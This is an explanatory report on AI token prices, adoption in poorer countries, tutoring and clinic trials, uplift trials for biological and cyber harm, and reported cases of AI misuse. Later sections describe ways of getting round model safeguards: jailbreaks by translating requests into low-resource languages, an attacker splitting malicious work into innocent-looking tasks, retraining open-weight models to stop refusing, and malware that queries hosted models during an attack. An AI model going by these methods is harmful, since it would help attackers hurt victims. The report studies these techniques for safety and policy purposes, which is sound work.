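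When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it published a comparison of the new model's tokeniser with GPT-4's. With the old tokeniser, a short greeting took 27 tokens in English, 90 in Hindi and 159 in Telugu, a language of southern India. With the new one, it took 24, 31 and 45. The price of the Hindi greeting fell from 3.3 times that of the English one to 1.3 times, and the price of the Telugu greeting fell from 5.9 times to 1.9. The new tokeniser saved Hindi and Telugu speakers more than most list-price cuts did.

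The price gap between languages can also narrow without any language becoming cheaper to use. The change Willison measured in Claude Sonnet 5 raised token counts sharply for English but hardly at all for Chinese. Chinese became 29 per cent cheaper relative to English only because English became more expensive.

Extra tokens raise costs for a school or clinic that pays by use, but not for someone with unlimited free messages. They also slow replies and take up some of the limited text a model can process at once.

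### India's free year

The largest national giveaways began in India in 2025. In July, the mobile operator Airtel offered its roughly 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, a paid AI search service. On 30 October, Google and Airtel's rival Jio announced 18 free months of Google's AI Pro plan, at first for customers aged 18 to 25 with 5G plans. OpenAI made ChatGPT Go free for a year from 4 November.

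The earliest free one-year subscriptions to Perplexity ended in July 2026, and the earliest to ChatGPT Go ended in November. The Jio offer lasts until at least the end of April 2027 for its first subscribers. ChatGPT Go renews at the full price of 399 rupees a month unless the subscriber cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026).

No public figures were available in early December for how many people had kept paying. Early renewal numbers would be hard to interpret anyway, because they would include people who had forgotten to cancel. A better measure would be how many people still pay for and use the service several months after the first charge.

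OpenAI seems to have expected price to be a problem. In August, some subscribers who tried to cancel were offered three months at 99 rupees, a 75 per cent discount. Kanchwala reports in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* that the offer could appear after subscribers gave price as their reason for cancelling and chose Gemini as their alternative. That month OpenAI also announced advertisements for free and Go users in India and removed the limit on free text messages. Subscribers who mainly wanted text chat now had less reason to pay for Go, and Jio customers could use Google's paid plan for free.

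### Who uses AI, by country income

Microsoft publishes the most regular international estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the reporting period. The figures up to the first quarter of 2026 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and those for the second quarter come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

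| | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Gap between North and South, in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |

Microsoft describes a widening divide in AI use between the Global North and South. The gap has grown in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. People in the North were 1.75 times as likely as people in the South to use AI in early 2025 and 1.78 times as likely a year later, because use grew by about a quarter in both. The world average also implies that about four-fifths of working-age people, and roughly two-thirds of AI users, live in the South.

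Rates of AI use vary widely across the "Global South". In the first quarter of 2026, the rate was 23.1 per cent in South Africa, according to IT-Online. iAfrica gives 14.8 per cent for Egypt, 10.1 for Nigeria, 8.7 for Kenya and less than 8 for Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia. Microsoft's earlier *AI Diffusion Report* found that the gap in use widens sharply where GDP per head is below $20,000. Even after adjusting for income and internet access, it found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text.

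Internet access explains much of the gap in AI use. About 90 per cent of people in the North are online, compared with 66 per cent in the South. If the South had the North's level of access, and the proportion of its internet users who use AI stayed the same, its rate in early 2026 would have been about 21 per cent instead of 15, closing nearly half the gap. The calculation is partly circular, though, because Microsoft uses internet access to scale up its own data.

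Those data come from Microsoft's products, with adjustments for each country's mix of devices and operating systems. The adjustments matter most where people go online only by phone, as many do in Africa. A survey reported by DataReportal in July 2025 found that 42 per cent of Kenyan internet users had used ChatGPT in the previous month. If half of Kenyans are online, that is about 21 per cent of the population, more than twice Microsoft's later figure for all AI products. Online surveys tend to reach younger, better educated people, so the true figure may lie between the two.

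Other sources have different biases:

- World Bank researchers Liu, Huang and Wang estimated in 2025 that 24 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income ones. They relied on website traffic, which misses people who use the phone app.
- Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 found that use of Claude per person rose by about 0.7 per cent for each 1 per cent of extra GDP per head. At that rate, one would expect Indians to use it about a eleventh as much as Americans. Claude's users include many programmers, so the index says less about ordinary chat.
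- OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. A country that goes from 1 to 2 per cent has doubled its use, while one that goes from 30 to 36 per cent has grown by only a fifth but added six times as many users per head.

All these sources find less AI use in poorer countries, even though free chatbots are available in most of them. This suggests that token prices are not the main obstacle. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* instead lists weaknesses in electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions as obstacles.

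Language also seems to matter. Twelve of the fifteen economies where use grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and early 2026 are in Asia, led by South Korea at 43 per cent, Thailand at 36 and Japan at 34. Thailand started from a low level, and use there had reached only 13.4 per cent by the second quarter of 2026, according to the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026). Microsoft attributes much of the surge to better performance in Asian languages and notes that use in South Korea jumped after the release of GPT-5, which was much better at Korean. The timing alone does not prove that language was the cause, but token prices fell everywhere at once, so they cannot easily explain why use grew faster in Asia than in other regions.

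### Where DeepSeek gained users

By the end of 2025, DeepSeek had 89 per cent of the market in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and about 43 per cent in Russia. EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world* cites these figures from Microsoft and credits DeepSeek's free chatbot and open models with attracting users in price-sensitive regions.

Price probably does not explain the highest shares. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, Russia, Belarus or Cuba, so people there had few convenient alternatives at any price. ChatGPT was also free where it was available.

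Africa is a better test because American chatbots compete there. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* reports that DeepSeek's popularity is surging across the continent, helped by promotion and partnerships with companies such as the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. It is hard to tell how much of that growth came from price and how much from marketing.

Most people who use DeepSeek's chatbot never download a model. The open licence matters more to local software companies, which can adapt a model to a regional language and run it wherever they can rent GPUs. Counts of chatbot users exclude people who use DeepSeek's models through these companies' apps.

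### Tutoring in Sierra Leone

Field trials can show whether access to AI improves outcomes. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial that enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms at 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone's Port Loko District. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the mathematics classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The other classes had ordinary lessons.

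Pupils used Gemini's Guided Learning mode, which prompts them with questions and seldom gives them the answer. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, and the class then discussed what it had learned. Teachers in both groups attended the same one-day training, so the training cannot explain a difference between the groups.

Classes with Gemini scored 0.258 standard deviations higher at the end (95 per cent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488), which would move a pupil from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes this gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. It equals more than a year because, under this conversion, pupils in low- and middle-income countries typically advance by only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations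 a year.

The estimate is fairly uncertain. Without adjusting for earlier test scores, the gain is 0.216 and its confidence interval includes zero. The adjustment is reasonable because the Gemini classes started 0.17 standard deviations behind. A more serious puzzle is that the entire benefit came from grade 8, where the effect was about 0.35, compared with −0.08 in grade 7. Only 16 of the 48 classes were in grade 7, so chance may explain the negative result, but a ministry planning to use Gemini with younger pupils should want another trial first.

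Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more. The estimated effect was

effect = 0.250 + 0.195 × starting mathematics score

with both measured in standard deviations. A pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and a pupil one below gained about 0.06. Starting reading scores made no clear difference, although one teacher said that poor reading left many pupils calling for help at once.

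The trial compared ordinary teaching with classes that had Gemini, tablets, pair work, a new lesson structure and the excitement of something new. A third group with the same tablets and pair work but ordinary exercise software would have shown how much the AI model added. The charity EducAid also placed a monitor in each school to charge devices and fix technical problems, which is help that most schools would lack. Even so, teachers named internet and power failures as their main difficulty.

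Google helped design and run the trial of its own product. However, the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, and an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

### A tutoring programme in Nigeria

The World Bank study *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested an after-school programme in Nigeria in which first-year senior secondary pupils practised English for six weeks with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot then based on GPT-4. Those randomly offered a place scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English, and 0.31 higher on a test that also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI. The researchers calculated that the programme was among the most cost-effective ways of improving learning.

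The English result is the fairer measure of learning, because pupils who had spent six weeks using AI and computers could be expected to know more about both. These pupils also received extra lessons that the comparison group did not, so some of the gain may have come from more time spent on English. The trial in Sierra Leone avoided this problem by replacing existing lessons. Stronger pupils gained more in Nigeria too. Girls also gained more than boys there, but there was no clear difference between them in Sierra Leone.

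### A clinic and small businesses in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool called AI Consult. It runs inside Penda's medical records software and checks a clinician's notes at several points in a visit. If it detects a possible mistake, it displays a yellow or red warning, but the clinician makes the decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics.

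Outside doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly. The errors may still have been harmful, since most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, and a study would need many more patients to detect a drop in serious complications. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powered the tool, co-wrote the study.

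At first, clinicians left many of the warnings on their screens unresolved. They acted on more of them after Penda changed when the warnings appeared, trained staff to use them and tracked how staff responded.

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues report a five-month trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. Half could ask a GPT-4 mentor for business advice through WhatsApp, while the others received a standard business guide. The mentor had no effect on average business performance. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well before the trial improved by just over 15 per cent, but those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse.

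The struggling entrepreneurs also used the mentor, so lack of access does not explain their losses. Their messages suggest that they asked about harder problems, where general advice was less useful or even harmful. This explanation comes from exploratory analysis and is less certain than the main result.

### What cheap tokens contributed

No pupil, clinician or entrepreneur in these studies paid for tokens, and none of the studies varied the price. Estimates of what the tokens would have cost can still indicate how much a price cut would have saved. The table compares the cost of a large model with that of GPT-5.6 Luna. The Sierra Leone figures use the number of replies recorded in the trial, and all other usage is assumed.

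| Study | Assumed use | Cost with a large model | Cost with GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, per pupil | about 65 replies, each with 3,000 input and 1,500 output tokens | $2.73 at Gemini 4's December price | $0.16 |
| Penda Health, per visit | 5 checks, each with 3,000 input and 300 output tokens | 5.3 cents at GPT-4o's price in early 2025 | 0.5 cents |
| Kenyan entrepreneurs, per person | 100 replies, each with 1,000 input and 300 output tokens | $4.80 at GPT-4's original price | $0.06 |

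Other costs are larger in Sierra Leone. A $150 tablet shared by two pupils costs $75 per pupil, or about $19 if four classes take turns with it. If a monitor earned $100 a month, two months' pay would add $2.75 for each of the roughly 73 Gemini pupils at a school, as much as all the tokens. The schools also had power cuts, which free tokens would not have prevented.

Token prices matter more when a government wants to expand a programme. For a million pupils, the same use would cost $2.7 million with the large model and about $160,000 with Luna. The saving could pay for many tablets, provided that Luna taught as well as the large model. The trial used only Google's larger Pro models, so it did not test whether Luna would.

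At Penda, cheap inference made it practical to check every visit, not just the difficult ones, but even the higher price would have been a small part of the cost of seeing a patient. Cheaper tokens would have saved the Kenyan entrepreneurs a few dollars each without improving the advice. Low prices made wide access affordable in these cases, but teachers, managers and users' own judgement had more influence on what people gained.

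Adapting AI to local conditions could help the people who now benefit least from it. One teacher in Sierra Leone described Gemini explaining a mathematics topic in Krio, the country's most widely spoken language. The Kenyan AI mentor might have done less damage if it had had more information about local markets or had referred users to a human adviser for harder decisions. Lower token prices do not provide the local staff and testing that such changes require.

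### Weaker safeguards and cheaper scams

Safety training has also worked less well in some languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful English requests into languages with little digital text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Attackers who could try several of these languages got harmful answers to 79 per cent of the requests, compared with less than 1 per cent in English.

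GPT-4 is now an old model, and developers have since improved both their safeguards and their models' command of other languages. A model that understands Zulu well is more likely to recognise a dangerous request, but its answer will also be more useful if it fails to refuse. Weak safeguards also leave people who speak these languages less protected from bad advice about medicines or self-harm.

Cheap, fluent translation helps fraudsters reach victims whose languages they do not speak. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that scams cost people in East and Southeast Asia $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023. In 2024 it reported that mentions of deepfake services for criminals had risen more than sixfold on the online channels it monitored. Deepfake services do not account for all those losses, and many gangs rely on trafficked workers forced to message victims all day. Software that writes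 the messages may let a gang contact more people with the same workforce, or operate with fewer captives.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

A country's schools and clinics can lose affordable access to a foreign model even if its list price never changes, because the local currency can weaken. In June 2023, a dollar bought about 460 Nigerian naira. By late 2024 it bought more than 1,500, so the price of a $20 subscription rose from about 9,200 naira to more than 30,000. Keeping the naira price steady would have required a 69 per cent cut in the dollar price, which is larger than the 54 per cent fall in Silicon Data's average token price between May and October 2026.

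Suppliers can also end introductory prices, as OpenAI did for Indian users whose free year expired, or change the product. Six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro as part of its normal update schedule. The new version was probably better, but the schools had no say in the change. A clinic that tested a model on its own patients' records would have to repeat the tests after every replacement.

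An open-weight model reduces these risks, because another host can run it if the first raises its price, but it does not remove them. The GPUs are usually foreign, hosts charge in dollars, and American chip restrictions could delay new Chinese models. Running a model the size of DeepSeek's R1 on nine rented H100s costs about $235,000 a year even when nobody is using it, which few schools or clinics could afford on their own.

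The World Bank recommends "small AI", its term for affordable, task-specific models that developers adapt to local languages and needs. A small model that answers questions about one country's mathematics syllabus might run on a school's own computer and keep working when the internet fails. The school would also avoid a monthly bill in dollars, though someone would still have to maintain the computer and check the answers.

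## Experiments on whether AI helps people cause harm

Researchers can measure AI's help with harmful tasks in much the same way as its benefits for pupils in Sierra Leone. In an uplift trial, they randomly give some participants access to AI and limit the others to ordinary web search. They then compare the two groups:

risk ratio = success rate with AI ÷ success rate with web search alone

If 30 per cent of people succeed with AI and 20 per cent succeed with a search engine, the risk ratio is 1.5. Without the search-engine group, one might credit AI with all 30 per cent.

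Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use proxy tasks, such as producing a harmless virus or writing a plan that nobody will carry out. The people who score the results aren't told which participants used AI, because an assessor who expects AI to help might score those participants more generously.

### Biology in the laboratory

The trials of 2023 and 2024 found no significant uplift. In RAND's study, 15 teams planned biological attacks, and the plans made with AI were not significantly more viable than those made without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out that RAND tested models from the summer of 2023. Those models are now so far behind current ones that the result is mainly of historical interest.

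By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to the evaluation group METR (2026). It was still unclear whether a beginner could use such advice in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of this so far. The research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory. Half could use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, the Gemini 2.5 series and o3, with GPT-5 available for the last two weeks. The developers' safety filters were switched off.

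Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with web search alone (6.6 per cent). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent with web search alone. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

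The results showed signs of a smaller benefit. More people got through in the AI group than in the comparison group at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. An unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they mostly lacked hands-on skill. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that bad advice was also to blame. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having made the right choices in a planning step that needed only a computer. Their notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a plan that could work. Since 12 people succeeded, the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than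 21 per cent.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. A repeat of the trial could well find more uplift, but nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on would-be attackers' inexperience for protection, because the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

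### Biology on a computer

AI made a much larger difference when novices worked on problems that required no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to AI models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the web (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

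The critique *Novice Uplift?* notes that accuracy rose from about 5 to 17 per cent, so most answers were still wrong. That is a ratio of only about 3.4, so the published figure presumably includes a statistical adjustment. AI models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Users who learn which answers to trust could therefore gain more than this study measured, even if the models never improve.

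Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon at the time, ran a larger planning trial with 527 non-experts and a frontier model that had not yet been released. One group wrote attack plans with web search, another wrote them with the model, and a third wrote them with web search and revised them with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers reported material uplift only if AI significantly improved both new and revised plans, by at least a tenth of the scoring scale. Only plans for radiological attacks met that standard, and they no longer did when the researchers added safeguards and repeated the test. Biology showed the least uplift.

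This standard is strict, because a model that greatly helped people write new plans but added little to existing ones would not meet it. The scores are also experts' guesses about plans that nobody tried.

Evidence on the newest models comes from smaller tests. In a planning exercise described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten people used Beam before its release and ten used the open-weight Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The report concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but establishing that would require a comparison group with web search alone, which the exercise lacked. The groups were also small. If one person in ten scores above zero, as with Beam, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 to about 45 per cent.

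*Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety tests, suggests that newer models give better help. People using Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average in a virology plan, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6. Nobody in either group produced a complete plan.

Token prices hardly matter for work of this kind. The heaviest AI user in Active Site's trial went through 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. Even if all of them had been output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2, at $40 per million, they would have cost $56.

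### Hacking and the inference budget

Hacking can use far more tokens. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports tests in which it gave AI agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt. No people took part, so the tests measure how much of an attack someone could hand over to AI, not how much AI adds to a person's own ability.

Each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

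An attacker's cost per success is again the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. The table combines those rates with the $10 average and then cuts the token price tenfold. It assumes cost is proportional to tokens and takes the success rate for 20 million tokens from the doubling rule.

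| Token price | Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 million | $0.40 | 5% | $8.00 |
| Original | 50 million | $10.00 | 30% | $33.33 |
| One-tenth | 2 million | $0.04 | 5% | $0.80 |
| One-tenth | 20 million | $0.40 | 23% | $1.75 |
| One-tenth | 50 million | $1.00 | 30% | $3.33 |

An attacker who keeps making long attempts saves $30 per success. That matters little to someone with a single valuable target, but someone breaking into 10,000 systems saves $300,000. If a failed attempt alerts the defender, the attacker may get only one try at each target. In that case, spending the same 40 cents as before raises the chance of success from 5 to 23 per cent. An attacker who can retry freely does better with many short attempts, if a short attempt can solve the task.

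In later work, AISI found that no model could complete a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 needed only 2.5 million to succeed almost every time on the longest of AISI's narrower tasks. A price cut therefore matters more for attacks that a model can only just complete than for these narrower tasks, where success rates can hardly rise further.

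More spending may help defenders less than attackers. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that agents solved more hacking challenges as their budgets rose, but did not meaningfully improve on a test of investigating attacks. Defenders may still benefit from cheaper tokens by running hacking agents against their own systems and fixing the flaws they find.

### Safeguards in open-weight models

The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, use separate software to check its inputs and outputs, and ban customers who abuse it. The developer can also vary these protections by customer, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, two versions of the same model.

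A downloaded open-weight model comes with only the safeguards built into its parameters, and the user can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Forkast notes that anyone can copy Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of parameters and run them on offline machines, out of reach of its developer, Moonshot.

Even before anyone removed its refusals, Kimi K3 helped with hacking tasks without objecting when British and American government institutes tested it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, TechInformed reports. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if somebody directed it and gave it initial access.

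Developers can instead try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models knew much less about that subject, with no noticeable loss elsewhere, and this largely remained true after retraining on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. That much retraining takes roughly nine hours on an H100 and costs about $26 at late-November rents, so the test does not establish how well the models would resist retraining by a well-funded group with more text. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in a prompt.

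*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 per cent of tasks, while a version trained without this filtering solved 90.5 per cent. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3 per cent, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

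The filter probably came too late to do more. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training, so it would have kept any hacking knowledge from K3's earlier training. Exploiting a software flaw also takes ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve.

The lower score's effect on attackers depends on why the model fails. If it can still solve every task but fails more often, an attacker needs an average of 1.23 attempts per success instead of 1.10, or 12 per cent more. Moonshot set K3.1 Pro's list price a third below K3's, which more than offsets the cost of the extra attempts. If the model can no longer solve some tasks, the lower price doesn't help attackers with those tasks, but they could switch to DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 per cent on the same test.

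### From a trial to a real attack

A higher success rate in a trial need not increase real harm by the same proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a future version of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This would follow if, for example, novices accounted for a quarter of the present risk and their share grew fivefold while the rest stayed the same.

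Trials can't test whether AI changes the number of people who attempt an attack, because the researchers choose how many people take part and pay them to try. If 100 people a year attempted an attack and 1 per cent succeeded, there would be one successful attack a year. Doubling the success rate would make it two. If AI also convinced 900 more people that an attack was feasible, and they all tried, there would be 20. AI could equally leave the number of attackers unchanged, since most people have no wish to hurt anyone.

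Real attackers also face different obstacles from volunteers. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But its volunteers could not ask a friend for help, study at home or continue after eight weeks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that organised groups can pool skills and equipment, and that insiders can get around checks that would stop a stranger. Volunteers working alone cannot represent either, so evidence about who attempts attacks, and how often, has to come from cases of actual misuse.

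## Reported cases of misuse and defence

Criminals, governments and activists have used commercial AI models to do harm, and AI companies now publish some of the cases they find. The most detailed collection is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose notable cases rather than typical ones, so the report is a better guide to what attackers can do with AI than to how many use it.

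### How attackers got access

An Iranian attacker used free Claude accounts, spread across 16 one-person organisations, to write spying software aimed at people in Iran. The web pages meant to deliver it were disguised as tools for getting round censorship. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but was less reliable at refusing when the attacker split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. Because the accounts were free, replacing a banned one cost little. International bank cards generally don't work in Iran, so having to pay at all might have been a bigger obstacle than the price.

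In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist got free access to AI by stealing API keys (the passwords that let software use a paid AI service) that their owners had accidentally left in public files. For a month, the activist used the keys to attack European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. AI agents looked for weaknesses, reviewed code and checked one another's findings. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and published a search engine for looking up a political movement's supporters by name. AI let one person do the work of a team, which mattered more here than the price of tokens. Lower prices would have saved the activist nothing, because the owners of the keys paid.

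In Mali, a Claude subscriber, probably a consultant to the state intelligence service, used the model to do most of the programming for a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The system generates a dossier on any phone number without requiring a court order. A subscription costs far less than a team of engineers, but a government that can monitor three national phone networks could have paid much more. Anthropic banned the subscriber, which ended the programming help, but the system kept running because a model on local computers generates the dossiers.

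Attackers can also use hosted open-weight models. PROMPTSTEAL, malware that the Russian state hacking group APT28 used against Ukraine, prompted a model on the hosting site Hugging Face to generate commands to run on the victim's computer. Ukraine's computer emergency team described the malware in July 2025, and SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025) lists it among the malware families that Google identified. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a shift from using AI to save time towards malware that queries a model during an attack. At $1 per million tokens, a 700-token request costs less than a tenth of a cent, so price can hardly have mattered. Easy access mattered because the malware needed only a connection to the host, and the model's developer could not see the requests.

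Automated filters and in-house investigators find most of the misuse cases that developers publish. Anthropic used both to identify 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Outsiders sometimes help, as when a tip from researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group led Anthropic to a pro-Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic.

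### Fraud and propaganda by the million words

A low price per message matters most to operators who send millions of messages. One Chinese app studio, which reached Claude through unauthorised resellers, ran more than 20 dating apps on which the studio promised users they would chat with real people. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played over 4,700 invented characters and wrote about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, who had to pay to keep chatting. The studio also hired real people for tasks such as live video calls, which made the apps look genuine.

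The amount the studio paid is unknown. If each message took 1,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens, the two weeks would have cost roughly $2,950, or 12 cents per user, at $1 and $5 per million tokens, the list price of Anthropic's cheapest model before its autumn price cut. People writing one message a minute for $2 an hour would have cost about $79,000. Using AI instead would have saved about $76,000, and the later 90 per cent price cut would have saved only another $2,700.

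The price cut could still increase the number of victims. If a scam earns an average of 5 cents per person contacted, it loses money when the messages cost 12 cents per person and makes money when they cost about 1 cent. Anthropic similarly argues that automation makes once-unprofitable targets worth attacking. But criminals also have to find victims, collect payments and avoid arrest, and tokens are a small part of their total costs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make its existing work faster and more accurate.

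Propaganda is even cheaper to write, but it still needs an audience. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and amplified them with hundreds of false social media accounts. If each article took 2,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, generating them all would have cost about $420 even at the price of Anthropic's Opus models. Few real readers responded, and halving token prices would have saved the agency about $210 without attracting more. The radio operation in the Central African Republic reached far more people because it was already on FM radio.

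### Whether AI fraud is growing

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). It received 22,364 such complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million. The table compares these losses with IC3's totals for each type of crime and with the overall total that PPC Land reports.

| Type of crime | AI-related losses | All reported losses | AI-related share |
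|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email fraud | $30 million | $3 billion | 1.0% |
| False technical support | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 0.9% |
| Romance and false-friend scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| All types | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4.3% |

Total losses rose 26 per cent in 2025, but without AI figures for 2024 it is impossible to tell how much AI contributed. The count depends on victims mentioning AI, and many never learn whether a person or a model wrote to them. The FBI believes this hides much of AI's role in investment fraud. The count may also include frauds that did not use AI, because a victim may mention AI only because the swindler offered shares in a fake AI company. Some criminals would also have taken the same money without AI.

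### Sexual images of children

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports for American law enforcement, has counted reports linked to generative AI since 2023. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives totals of 4,700 for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. Most of the more than 20-fold increase from 2024 to 2025 came from a single company's reporting, so it is not a reliable measure of how much AI abuse grew.

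Amazon submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and none contained enough information for investigators to act on. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon had been scanning material collected to train its models and comparing it with a database of known abuse images. The reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for different reasons. Amazon sent 380,000 of the 485,000 reports with that box ticked in the first half of 2025, and said that none of its reports involved an AI-generated image. Many were false matches, because Amazon had deliberately set its scan to flag too much rather than too little.

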